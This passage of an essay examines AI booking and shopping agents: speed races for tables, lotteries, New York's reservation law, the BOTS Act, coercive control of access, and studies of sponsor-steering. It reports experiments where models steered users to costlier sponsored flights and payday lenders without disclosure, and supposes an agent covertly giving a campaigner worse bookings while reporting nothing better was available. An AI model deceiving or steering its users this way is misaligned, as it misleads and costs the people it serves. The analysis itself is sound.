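This differs from the power that comes with being a gatekeeper. To charge a high commission, a provider needs sellers that depend on it, and this restaurant doesn't. Steering changes which restaurant a user goes to, whereas A determines which person gets in, without misleading anyone about the restaurants or taking money from the restaurants. Requiring each agent to be loyal to its own user wouldn't help. A law firm that represented 60 clients who all wanted the same ten tables would have a conflict of interest, however honest its lawyers were.

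A could make a lot of money from the premium plan. Suppose each of the 60 people would pay up to $60 for a table, on top of the meal. If 20 of them buy the plan, they take all ten tables. Each has a one in two chance, so the plan is worth up to $30 to each of them, or $600 in total. If all 60 buy it, each has a one in six chance and would pay up to $10, again $600 in total. They are then paying for the same chance they had before the plan existed, but anyone who cancels has no chance of a table. A could collect everything people were willing to pay for the tables, even though the restaurant chose not to charge for them.

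People don't subscribe to an agent just for one dinner, so the $600 is an upper limit. The example also depends on A's agents always being first. If the other 40 people use an equally fast agent from provider B, A's users get six tables on average and B's users get four, so competition restores the chances of the people outside A. But A can still give its six tables to its premium users and leave its other 50 users with nothing. B could attract those 50 by promising a fair draw, but they would have to trust B to run one.

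There is no evidence that any provider puts some users ahead of others for the same table. But agents from the same provider can already do more for some users than for others. *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (Loosemore, 2026) notes that Meta gave telephone calls only to Muse's paying subscribers. If a restaurant takes bookings only by phone, Muse can ring it only for those subscribers. Jackson suspects that checking for a table all day would also require a premium subscription, because of the computing it uses. Limits like these can affect who gets a table even if the provider didn't have restaurants in mind.

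Openly favouring premium customers is also an established business. American Express, which owns Resy, lets holders of its more expensive cards book tables that other diners can't, and alerts them earlier when a table becomes free. Participating restaurants agree to this and American Express advertises it, so a diner without the card can find out why someone else got the table. A provider whose agent favoured premium customers could hide this from both diners and restaurants.

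### Drawing lots instead of racing

The restaurant could remedy this by collecting requests for a day and then drawing lots, as in the last line of the table, so that arriving first gives no advantage. Hakimov and colleagues proposed this kind of *batch system* for public appointments, mainly to put resellers out of business.

It should work because of how resellers use a first-come system. A reseller books a free appointment under an invented name and finds a buyer. The office will check the buyer's passport, so the name on the booking has to change. Late at night, when few people are looking, the reseller cancels the appointment and rebooks it a second later in the buyer's name.

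A batch system prevents the last step. When the reseller cancels, the appointment goes into the next draw, where the buyer has the same chance as any other applicant. The reseller can still enter the buyer in the draw, but buyers can do that themselves for free, so the reseller has nothing to sell.

Hakimov and colleagues tested the two systems in laboratory experiments, with participants playing appointment seekers and scalpers. In the first-come system, scalpers booked slots and sold them at a profit when demand was high enough. As the theory had predicted, they were not active in the batch system.

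The experiment is good evidence about resale but weaker evidence about personal agents, which it didn't include. Someone whose agent books a table for their own dinner doesn't need to change the name on the booking. The important part of the design for them is that all requests in a batch count equally, whether they arrive in the first second or the last hour.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues against speed races on stock exchanges. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time as they arrive. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 index moves in Chicago, the New York price of a fund that tracks the same index should move too, and whoever trades first in the brief gap before it does makes a nearly certain profit. Between 2005 and 2011 the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same because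 somebody was always first. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that shortened the round trip between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Budish, Cramton and Shim concluded that faster technology would never end the race, because the prize comes from exchanges processing orders one at a time. They proposed that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, such as one second, and then hold an auction. With a one-second interval, a trader who is a millisecond faster would benefit only when news arrives in the last millisecond, or one time in a thousand.

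The same calculation applies to restaurants. If a person takes 30 seconds longer than an agent to request a table, the delay matters in a 24-hour batch only if they start in the last 30 seconds, which is 1/2,880 of the day. An exchange can then give the shares to whoever bids most, but a restaurant that doesn't want to auction its tables needs some other way to choose, such as a lottery.

A lottery run by the restaurant also takes away most of A's power to choose among its own users. If each request carries the diner's name and the booking can't be transferred, the draw picks a person, and A has nothing to distribute. A could still cheat by submitting only its premium users' requests. Without the requests of A's other 50 users, the ten premium users would compete with only the 40 outsiders, and each one's chance would rise from one in ten to one in five. The restaurant could prevent this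 by sending a receipt directly to every applicant, so that anyone who didn't get one would know their agent hadn't applied.

Duplicate entries are a more serious weakness. If A enters each of its users under five email addresses and the other 40 people apply once each, the draw contains 340 entries, 300 of them from A. Each of A's users then has about a 15 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent for everyone else. Unless the draw checks who is applying, applicants will compete to submit the most entries instead of to be first.

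Draws also inconvenience honest people. Diners must wait a day to find out whether they have a table, and those who apply to four restaurants may win two and cancel one. When someone cancels at five o'clock for the same evening, there is little time for another draw. A restaurant could keep an ordered waiting list for these tables, since constant checking doesn't move anyone up a list. Yelp already runs waitlists for restaurants, and Komando points out that ChatGPT can join one for the user. An agent would still help its user join early, but it would give them no advantage after that.

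When a lottery replaces first-come, first-served booking, the people who lose most are those who used to get in first. Some of them had fast agents, but others cared enough to set an alarm, and the lottery gives them the same chance as someone who applied on a whim.

### Who loses from identity checks, deposits and priority for need

*Identity checks* limit each person to one request and make a booking hard to resell. They suit visa interviews and driving tests, where the office already checks a passport or licence. Restaurants rarely ask for identification, so a reseller can tell the buyer which name to give at the door. A restaurant that did check would annoy its customers and have to protect their data. People without the right documents would lose out, and so would people who rely on someone else to book, such as an elderly person whose daughter makes the appointments.

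In November 2025 the British government announced that learner drivers would be the only people able to book and change their tests. Driving instructors had often done this for their pupils, so the rule shuts out honest helpers as well as resellers. Its effect on AI agents is less clear. An agent using a learner's login looks to the booking site like the learner, and it can check for earlier dates all night. The identity check limits how many tests one person can hold, but not how often they can search for dates.

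Banning agents would hurt some people who need one. Loosemore, who helped set up the British government's digital service, asks whether letting Muse telephone for a disabled person could count as a "reasonable adjustment". The Equality Act 2010 requires organisations to make such adjustments so that disabled people can use their services. Someone who can't speak on the phone has a strong claim. Loosemore also fears that other people will use the argument as a pretext, and a restaurant can't tell whether an agent is calling for someone who needs it.

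*Deposits* discourage people from holding tables they don't intend to use. If a restaurant takes $20 a head, a party of four that holds three tables has to put down $240, and will probably choose one. Restaurants once resisted deposits, which Prospect's *"No-shows" are jeopardising restaurants* (2020) describes as "the unthinkable". In 2024, Los Angeles introduced a non-refundable deposit of $10 a player on its public golf courses after complaints that brokers were booking and reselling tee times.

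But an agent with a saved card can pay a deposit in a second, faster than a person can take out their wallet. Deposits also exclude people who can't leave $80 with a restaurant for a month, and that exclusion matters more when a public service charges the deposit. If agents make it easy to dispute cancellation charges with long legal letters, some restaurants may stop enforcing those charges.

*Priority for need* is already normal in hospitals, where a patient with chest pain goes before one with a sore knee. It makes speed irrelevant if someone reliable assesses the need. It mainly disadvantages people whose need is real but hard to prove, and those who describe it modestly. Agents could make this worse because they can write a moving story for anyone. Ashwin Deshmukh, who co-owns the Manhattan bistro Jean's, told Grub Street that restaurants now get AI-written emails asking to move a table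 for six because someone is dying. A restaurant can ignore such an email, but a doctor's receptionist who reads a hundred urgent-sounding requests has to find the few that are true. A service that relies on patients' written accounts would need more nurses or doctors to check them.

A restaurant could also keep some tables for people who walk in. Agents have no advantage in getting these tables because software can't turn up in person. But this favours people who live nearby and have an evening to spare. Someone who has to travel for an hour and leave a babysitter at home won't risk being turned away.

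None of these rules suits everything. A draw with identity checks fits driving tests and visa interviews, where people can wait a day for an answer and an official sees their documents. For restaurants, a draw combined with a small deposit and a few tables for walk-ins may be enough. Doctors would still have to put need first. In each case the seller or public body can make the change without help from the providers. Many have little reason to, though, since a restaurant that is full every Saturday earns the same whoever sits at the tables.

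### New York's reservation law and the BOTS Act

New York passed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act in December 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. Lawmakers wanted to stop websites that sold tables at popular restaurants, sometimes for hundreds of dollars, without the restaurants' permission. The law forbids third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. A violation can cost up to $1,000.

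Jackson asked whether the new AI booking apps break this law, and the answer isn't obvious. The law defines a reservation service broadly, as a website, app or other internet service that offers or arranges reservations and doesn't belong to the restaurant's owner. Muse and ChatGPT could both fit that definition, but the prohibition covers listing, advertising, promoting and selling reservations. An agent that logs in to its user's own Resy account and takes a free table arguably does none of these. A start-up that charges people to get them into named restaurants is much closer to what lawmakers wanted to stop.

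The law also doesn't limit how fast agents can check for tables or book them. It applies to services, so a diner whose homemade agent checks Resy 200 times an hour is probably breaking Resy's terms but not New York's statute. A provider that has agreements with restaurants can book as fast as the restaurants allow and favour its premium users.

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, is a federal law that covers tickets to concerts, plays, sports and similar public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't apply to restaurant tables, driving tests or doctors' appointments. The act makes it illegal to get around a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. It also forbids anyone who took part in the violation, or should have known about it, from selling the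 resulting tickets.

The act bans getting around a seller's controls, not bots themselves. An agent that waits in the online queue, passes every check honestly and buys two tickets where the limit is four doesn't break it, but one that solves a puzzle meant to keep software out, or opens extra accounts to get past the limit, might. The ban applies even if the buyer wants the tickets for personal use rather than resale.

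In practice, the authorities have pursued businesses. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act together with the states, brought its first cases only in January 2021, accusing three New York ticket brokers of using bots and false accounts to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The commission would probably not pursue a fan for using an agent to buy two seats. The agent's provider would be a more likely target if its software routinely bypassed ticket sellers' controls.

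Neither law would apply to provider A in the ten-table example if its agents used an approved connection and it sold no reservations. Its premium users could then take every table on Saturday without anyone breaking a rule.

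## The case that control of access could become coercive power

In the ten-table example, provider A used its speed to favour premium subscribers. It could use the same power against a user it disliked. If A put one journalist last every time, she would be no more able to tell than the other diners who missed out. Missing a dinner is no great loss, but failing to get train tickets, flats and doctors' appointments the same way would make it much harder to do her job.

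Colville fears that companies that run agents could come to control access to essential services, and that they, or governments with influence over them, could use that control to coerce people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant imagines people delegating more and more decisions to tools that two companies own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that taking part in society will require AI systems that a handful of corporations control.

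A concentrated market isn't enough to turn control of access into coercive power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a permanent loss of power has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

### From convenience to coercion

Suppose a woman is campaigning against a data centre that her agent's provider wants to build. She has used the agent for years. It stores the details of her doctor, her bank and her usual trains, so she rarely books anything herself. Most of her neighbours have agents too. Her doctor's office has stopped answering the phone and the railway has closed its ticket office, because hardly anyone used them.

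The provider can now make her life harder, even without refusing to act for her. Her agent could wait an hour before requesting an appointment, when the early ones have gone, or ignore the cheapest fare, and then report that nothing better was available. For the planning hearing, it could book her on a train that arrives after the vote. She may suspect something, but earlier trains are often full. If she complains, the provider can reply that its system worked normally, and nobody outside the company has the records to check.

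All of this could happen with an agent not much more capable than Muse, but only if the campaigner had no good alternative, and she currently has plenty.

### How the alternatives could disappear

The best objection to this argument, for now, is that people don't have to rely on any one agent. Today the campaigner could open ChatGPT instead of Muse, use the railway's website or ring the doctor. Agents still place only a tiny share of orders, and some restaurants are considering relying less on online booking.

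The objection gets weaker as more people use agents. Suppose a doctor's office pays someone $150 a day to answer the phone. If calls fall from 300 a day to three as patients switch to agents, the cost of each call rises from 50 cents to $50. The office then has a good reason to close the phone line, even though it means the campaigner no harm.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a large number of decisions like this could add up. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people influence them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff offices and armies. They think this need may matter more than votes, and that people overlook it because it has always existed. Their closest example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil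 revenue. Because it hardly needs to tax its citizens, it can give them less attention and spend its money on keeping the elite and the military loyal.

If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other states could end up in the same position without anyone planning it. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose to faster competitors, and people who avoided AI would miss out on more and more of social life. Kulveit and colleagues think some parts of culture might eventually be open only to people who use AI, much as people now need lawyers to navigate the legal system.

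Shopping agents mainly affect direct influence. Someone who wants to boycott a supermarket can stop going there, but when an agent chooses the shop, the boycott depends on the agent carrying it out. The rest of the argument has less to do with agentic commerce. An agent that orders groceries doesn't take away its user's income, and shops still want customers with money. The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose their alternatives without anyone intending it, but their paper isn't evidence that this has begun.

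### A provider, a government or an insider

What would protect the campaigner depends on who is trying to cut her off.

*A provider acting for itself* risks losing users if someone finds out. OpenAI lost users after its agreement with the Department of War. Suppose a provider has 100 million users and earns $50 a year from each. If 5 percent of them leave after a scandal, it loses $250 million a year. Even a 1 percent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $2.5 million a year, which is a lot to pay for obstructing one campaigner. But the provider might think the risk worth taking to stop a law that would cost it billions.

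A government has no customers to lose, and it can pressure every provider at once, in which case switching agents doesn't help. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's figures, three companies have most of the market, so a government that persuaded them would reach most users. It could issue a legal order, which a court can review, or apply informal pressure, which may leave a campaigner it targets with nothing to challenge.

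*An insider* might act without the company's knowledge. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to work normally while serving one person or a small group. The guide is mainly concerned with military systems and coups, so an engineer who hides an instruction about one user would be a much smaller case. The campaigner could escape by changing agents, but only if she had some reason to suspect hers.

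Harassing someone through an agent would also take fewer accomplices. In the past, an official who wanted a bank and a railway to obstruct someone had to instruct clerks, any of whom could refuse or tell a newspaper. Changing an agent's instructions might involve only two or three people. Kulveit and colleagues consider the discretion of human staff one of the checks on states, and 80,000 Hours expects AI to let small groups act without winning over a large workforce.

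### The payment blockade of WikiLeaks

Private companies have cut off a political target before. In November 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Silicon UK's *MasterCard The First To Lift "Banking Blockade" Against WikiLeaks* reports that Visa, MasterCard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America then stopped handling donations to it. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, American officials had pressed companies to drop WikiLeaks although no court had ruled that it broke the law. Andreas Fink, whose Icelandic company DataCell processed the donations, told Satter (2010) in *WikiLeaks' payment processor to sue card companies* that he found it hard to believe a company as large as Visa could "make a political decision".

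Just before the blockade, DataCell was processing about 70,000 euros a day for WikiLeaks, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Maverick. By WikiLeaks's own figures, donations then fell by 95 percent, though they would probably have dropped somewhat anyway once the cables were no longer front-page news. Finextra reports that within a year WikiLeaks had stopped publishing to concentrate on fighting the blockade. A handful of payment companies still did serious damage to WikiLeaks without touching its website.

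WikiLeaks got a slow and partial remedy. In June 2011 DataCell, which collected donations for WikiLeaks, signed a contract with Valitor, the Icelandic partner of Visa and MasterCard. Valitor opened the payment channel and promptly closed it. The Reykjavik District Court ordered Valitor to resume payments in July 2012, and Valitor lost its appeal in Iceland's Supreme Court on 24 April 2013, according to The Green Sheet. Card donations reopened later that year, but PayPal kept WikiLeaks's account frozen. DataCell won because Valitor had broken a contract, and no court found that card companies had to stay out of politics. A user whose contract lets the provider end the service at any time might have no such claim.

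The blockade was also public, so supporters could look for ways around it. From 2012, for example, the Freedom of the Press Foundation collected donations on WikiLeaks's behalf. People who use an AI agent and don't know that anyone is blocking them wouldn't think to look for a way around the block.

### What International Criminal Court officials lost

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on eleven of the court's officials, including eight judges, over investigations into American and Israeli officials. The sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the eleven sanctioned officials.

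The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his bank accounts, and Microsoft cancelled his court email address, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, had voted in 2020 to authorise an investigation into possible atrocities in Afghanistan, including by American troops. The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025) reports that after the United States sanctioned her, Amazon cancelled her account and its voice assistant, Alexa, stopped responding to her.

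Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under US sanctions, lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, according to Heise's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. He told journalists that he had booked a hotel in France through Expedia, an American travel company, and lost the reservation a few hours later because of the sanctions (Euronews, 2026). As far as anyone knows, the hotel had no objection to him, and the booking failed because it went through an American company.

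The effects also went beyond what American law required. Guillou said some banks automatically reject payments from sanctioned people. Other officials said non-American banks had closed their accounts, and Khan said a transfer to his ex-wife for their children led to a freeze on her account, according to Courthouse News. For Guillou, the worst losses were services with no European alternative.

Challenging these sanctions has also been slow. Three judges sued the Trump administration in June 2026, according to Reuters' *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (2026). MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that their case was still open on 9 October, when the United States imposed sanctions on the entire court. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with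 the court. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us". The European Union could use its blocking statute to stop European companies from complying with the sanctions, which might help with a Dutch bank but wouldn't make Amazon reopen an account.

WikiLeaks lost its payment services after informal pressure, without a court order. In the judges' case, the companies had a legal obligation, and nothing suggests that Amazon or Microsoft wanted to punish the judges. A government can therefore use a company to control a target's access to services, whatever the company thinks of the target.

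The closest documented case of political exclusion through a consumer assistant is Prost's Alexa, which stopped responding when Amazon closed her whole account. Amazon did this openly and because the law required it, and Alexa didn't make worse choices or bookings for her. There is no documented case of an agent secretly giving someone worse service because of their politics. That is only mildly reassuring, because agents like Muse have been on the mass market for a few months and hidden bias is hard to detect.

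### How a shift from 50 to 51 percent passes for bad luck

Suppose an honest agent would split travellers evenly between two similar hotels. One hotel belongs to a critic of the agent's provider, so the provider arranges for the other to get 51 percent of the bookings.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 bookings because they suspect an AI agent of favouring one of two hotels that should each win half. If the agent is unbiased, the hotel should win about 500, though chance alone often moves the number by 15 or 20. Auditors commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, which means the result looks suspicious only if the hotel wins at least 531. If the agent's bias gives the hotel a true share of 51 percent, it wins 510 on average and reaches 531 in only about one audit in ten.

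With 20,000 bookings, the bias is much easier to detect. An unbiased agent would give the hotel about 10,000, and a count above roughly 10,139 would look suspicious. A 51 percent share produces 10,200 on average, so an auditor would detect the bias about 80 percent of the time. In general, an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias requires about 2/*d*² bookings, where *d* is the shift from an even split (0.01 for a 51 percent share). Detecting a 55 percent share takes about 800 bookings, and a 60 percent share takes about 200. A test the size of the French authority's, with several hundred questions, could detect a 60 percent share but would usually miss a 51 percent share.

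Real audits are harder, because the auditor seldom knows that the fair share is exactly half. The auditor then has to measure the rate for both groups, and needs about 39,000 requests from each to tell whether the campaigner's supporters get a table 50 percent of the time and everyone else 51 percent. An auditor who checks 100 pairs of hotels will also find about five suspicious results by chance, and a standard strict enough to prevent that requires about 47,000 bookings for each pair. The provider could easily run the same checks on its own records.

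A one-percentage-point shift moves 10,000 bookings out of every million, which can matter to a hotel chain. It couldn't do much to the campaigner, because if she makes 100 bookings a year, it changes about one of them. To hurt her, the provider needs a much larger bias, which takes far less data to detect. If she would normally get half of the appointments she asks for and now gets a quarter, about 30 requests should be enough to show the difference. But she would have to know that half was normal, and she can't learn that from her own records.

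Secrecy also makes the bias less useful for coercion, because a threat works only if the person knows about it. Hidden bias can keep a campaigner away from a hearing, but if she thinks she was just unlucky with trains, she has no reason to stop campaigning. A provider could drop a hint or let rumours spread, but that would increase the risk of exposure. The American sanctions don't have this problem, because every judge at the court knows what happened to Prost and Guillou.

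### Which protections would last

Discrimination law would still prohibit some refusals of service however much people depended on agents, but it often doesn't cover politics. The main American federal law on access to hotels and restaurants bans discrimination over race, colour, religion and national origin, but not over political opinion. Britain's Equality Act protects some philosophical beliefs, though not support for a party as such. Even someone with a good claim would need evidence, and the provider may be the only one who has it.

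Fear of exposure protects users less when it is hard for them to leave. In the earlier example, a scandal cost the provider $250 million a year because 5 percent of its users left. If users depend on the agent so much that only 0.5 percent leave, the loss is $25 million a year. An insider has even less reason to fear losing customers, because the company bears that loss, though the insider could still lose their job or be prosecuted.

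Rival agents could help the campaigner find out what is happening as well as escape it. She could ask a second agent for the same trains and compare the results. If only one agent keeps finding the early train, she has some evidence that the other is withholding it. 80,000 Hours expects that strong commercial competition would give consumers access to increasingly capable models, which could reduce differences in power. Rival agents protect people as long as they can change agents and the providers are independent. This protection fails if a government has pressured all the providers.

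Banks and telephone companies already have similar power over access, and most people rarely worry about it. But telephone companies have long had legal duties to serve customers on equal terms, and a bank customer whose card stops working knows at once that something is wrong. An agent could give that customer a later appointment or a worse seat without refusing the request, so the customer might not notice. It may also see their messages and calendar as well as their payments.

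Few people need an agent now, though, whereas living without a bank account is very hard. The court's officials could manage without Alexa much more easily than without their credit cards. So a government that wants to cut someone off gains far more from controlling banks than from controlling agents. That could change if people came to rely on one agent for their payments, bookings and messages.

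## Whether agents choose for the user or for the provider

Few users of AI agents will ever face a government or company trying to cut them off, but almost all of them spend money, and sellers would like to influence where it goes. A more ordinary reason for a provider to let its agent act against its users is therefore that sellers may pay for it.

Imagine that a user asks an agent for a kettle and gets one that costs $45, although an equally good one costs $35. This could happen in four ways:

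- *Paid influence*: the maker of the $45 kettle pays the provider.
- *The provider's own interest*: the provider sells the $45 kettle itself, or saves on computing by ending the search early.
- *Accidental bias*: the model tends to pick whatever a shop lists first, though nobody intended it to.
- *Manipulation by a seller*: the seller has written a description that makes AI models overrate the kettle.

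In each case, the user loses $10 and can't tell from the kettle what went wrong. If the cause is paid influence or the provider's own interest, the provider makes money by leaving the agent as it is. The provider may gain nothing from an accidental bias or a seller's tricks, and would normally want to fix them before a rival with a better agent won its users. Any of the four causes can also take effect earlier, by keeping the cheaper kettle out of the set of products the agent considers.

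### When a commission outweighs the user's loss

Economists call a middleman whose advice depends partly on its own income a biased intermediary. A simple rule describes the temptation. Suppose an agent compares two products, and the worse one is worth $3 less to the user but pays the provider $4 more in commission. The agent picks the worse product when

weight on commission × commission gap > user's loss

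With a weight of 1, a dollar of commission counts as much as a dollar of the user's money. The left side is $4, which is more than $3, so the agent steers the user to the worse product. With a weight of 0.5, the left side is only $2, so the agent recommends the better product, as it does at any weight below 0.75.

This weight can follow from how easily users notice bad advice and leave, without anyone at the provider choosing it. Suppose a provider cares only about profit and would lose $50 if a user left. If each dollar a user loses makes them 1 percent more likely to leave, advice that loses the user $3 costs the provider $1.50 on average, much less than the $4 it gains. If each lost dollar makes them 3 percent more likely to leave, the same advice costs the provider $4.50 and is no longer worth giving. An agent can therefore give good advice even when its provider cares only about profit,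 if users are likely enough to notice bad advice and leave.

The rule also implies that steering is most likely when the options are almost equally good for the user. If two hotels are nearly equal, the user loses almost nothing by going to either, so even a tiny weight on commission decides which one the agent books. The guest may never mind, but the other hotel loses the sale. Steering can therefore give a provider a lot of power over sellers while doing little harm to each user.

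A provider that charges every seller the same percentage still has an incentive to steer users toward more expensive products. At 5 percent, it earns $5 on a $100 pair of headphones and $3 on a $60 pair.

In *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), the economists Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor show that an intermediary's bias towards a seller doesn't always hurt consumers, because the effect depends on how that seller makes money. A news site that improves its articles may earn more from each reader, because readers stay longer and see more advertisements. If a search engine favours that site, the extra readers give it more reason to improve. A shop, however, earns more from each customer by raising its price, and it can charge more if an agent sends it customers anyway. Most sellers that agents buy from are more like the shop than the news site.

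### Models that were told about a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weight 23 language models give to a sponsor. Each model played the booking assistant of a flight website that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model's options were two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other cost between $500 and $700.

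Although the instructions only nudged the models towards the sponsors, 18 of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half of the time, according to a summary by the marketing firm Goodie. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 about 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 percent. A passenger who took this advice would have lost at least $500. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

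*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download and run, with 100 trials per model. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent, and the OpenAI models did so in 53 percent.

In another test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book a flight with it. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored flight in 79 percent of trials, and in 71 percent of those it didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. In the most troubling test, the user was in financial distress and the assistant had been told to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 out of 1,000.

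These percentages are rough. Maier and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, and in their first attempt the grader hit its output limit before producing a verdict, so the sponsored flight appeared to win only 4.7 percent of the time. After they fixed this, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight in only 45 percent of trials, compared with about 71 percent in the original study. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

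The most useful result is that the rate fell sharply when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the flights, from 46.9 to 1 percent for the ten published models and from 53 percent to zero for OpenAI's. It is hard to recommend a flight at twice the price directly below a table showing both prices. But users have to think of asking, and someone who approves a single option on a phone screen probably won't. The table also can't include a flight that the agent never retrieved, and asking for one doesn't solve the payday lender problem.

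The experiments show that a few sentences of instructions from a provider could make its agent favour sponsors, and that the model's training often wouldn't prevent it. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the experiments aren't evidence that any provider has done this. The company that writes an agent's instructions may not have made the model. A travel website can rent a model from OpenAI and add its own list of favoured airlines, and any promise OpenAI makes about ChatGPT wouldn't cover that website.

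### Two thousand readers and a chatbot

A biased recommendation matters only if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

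| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

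Someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The accuracy column shows what percentage of the books people named as promoted were actually promoted, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. The chatbot influenced shoppers through what it wrote about the books. Warnings and labels reduced that influence by only 5.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. This suggests that disclosure alone may not protect shoppers.

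The secretive chatbot moved people about half as far from the 20 percent baseline as the open one did. A provider that wanted to avoid detection would therefore have less influence, though the secretive chatbot's 40.7 percent is still about twice what chance would produce.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. Each could keep the chosen book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When readers learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, so most who had wanted their book still did. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. In a real shop, the companies that pay for promotion may be the ones with worse products.

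Sellers of unsponsored books would have had more reason to complain. People chose these books 78 percent of the time on the search page but only 39 percent of the time with the persuasive chatbot. If those choices had been sales, these sellers would have lost half their business to competitors because of a change in the chatbot's instructions.

An agent could also influence the choice before it recommends anything, through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in a test with simulated shoppers. For example, an agent that asks about sound quality and battery life but never about budget will probably recommend expensive headphones. Each question is reasonable, and the recommendation may fit the answers perfectly.

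### Habits that nobody paid for

Agents can also make poor choices without anyone intending it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock online store that showed eight products at a time. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels so that they could measure how much each one affected the models' choices.

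A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only about 17 percent. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much. The bias also remained when they read a plain text list instead of a web page, so commerce protocols won't necessarily remove it.

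Labels had opposite effects depending on what they implied. This is how often each model chose a product that it would otherwise have picked 10 percent of the time:

| Label on the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A poster by the same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, extends the tests to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Position still affected each model differently, and the two labels still had opposite effects.

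Models avoid products labelled "Sponsored" in a shop but recommended sponsored flights to Mumbai, probably because the information appeared in different places. A model can weigh a label on a web page like any other fact about the product, but promoting a sponsor named in its own instructions looks like part of its job. If so, a model's tendency to avoid sponsored products protects users from the shop's advertisers but not from the provider's.

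The "Overall Pick" result also shows that a marketplace can influence what an agent buys even if it doesn't own the agent. It can let in an agent that is loyal to its user and still decide which product gets the badge and the top row.

Allouah and colleagues also found that the models often concentrated their choices on a few products and ignored others entirely. The products chosen most often differed between models, and an update could change them. Suppose one agent handles half of all kettle purchases and nearly always buys brand A. If a new version switches to brand B, brand A could lose most of its sales overnight, even if nobody planned or paid for the change.

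People have biases too, so agents should be compared with human shoppers. Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2026). According to the MIT Media Lab, the models were far more sensitive than people to the order of options, price, ratings and psychological nudges. But they treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a strict rule, so users who say clearly what they want can expect better choices.

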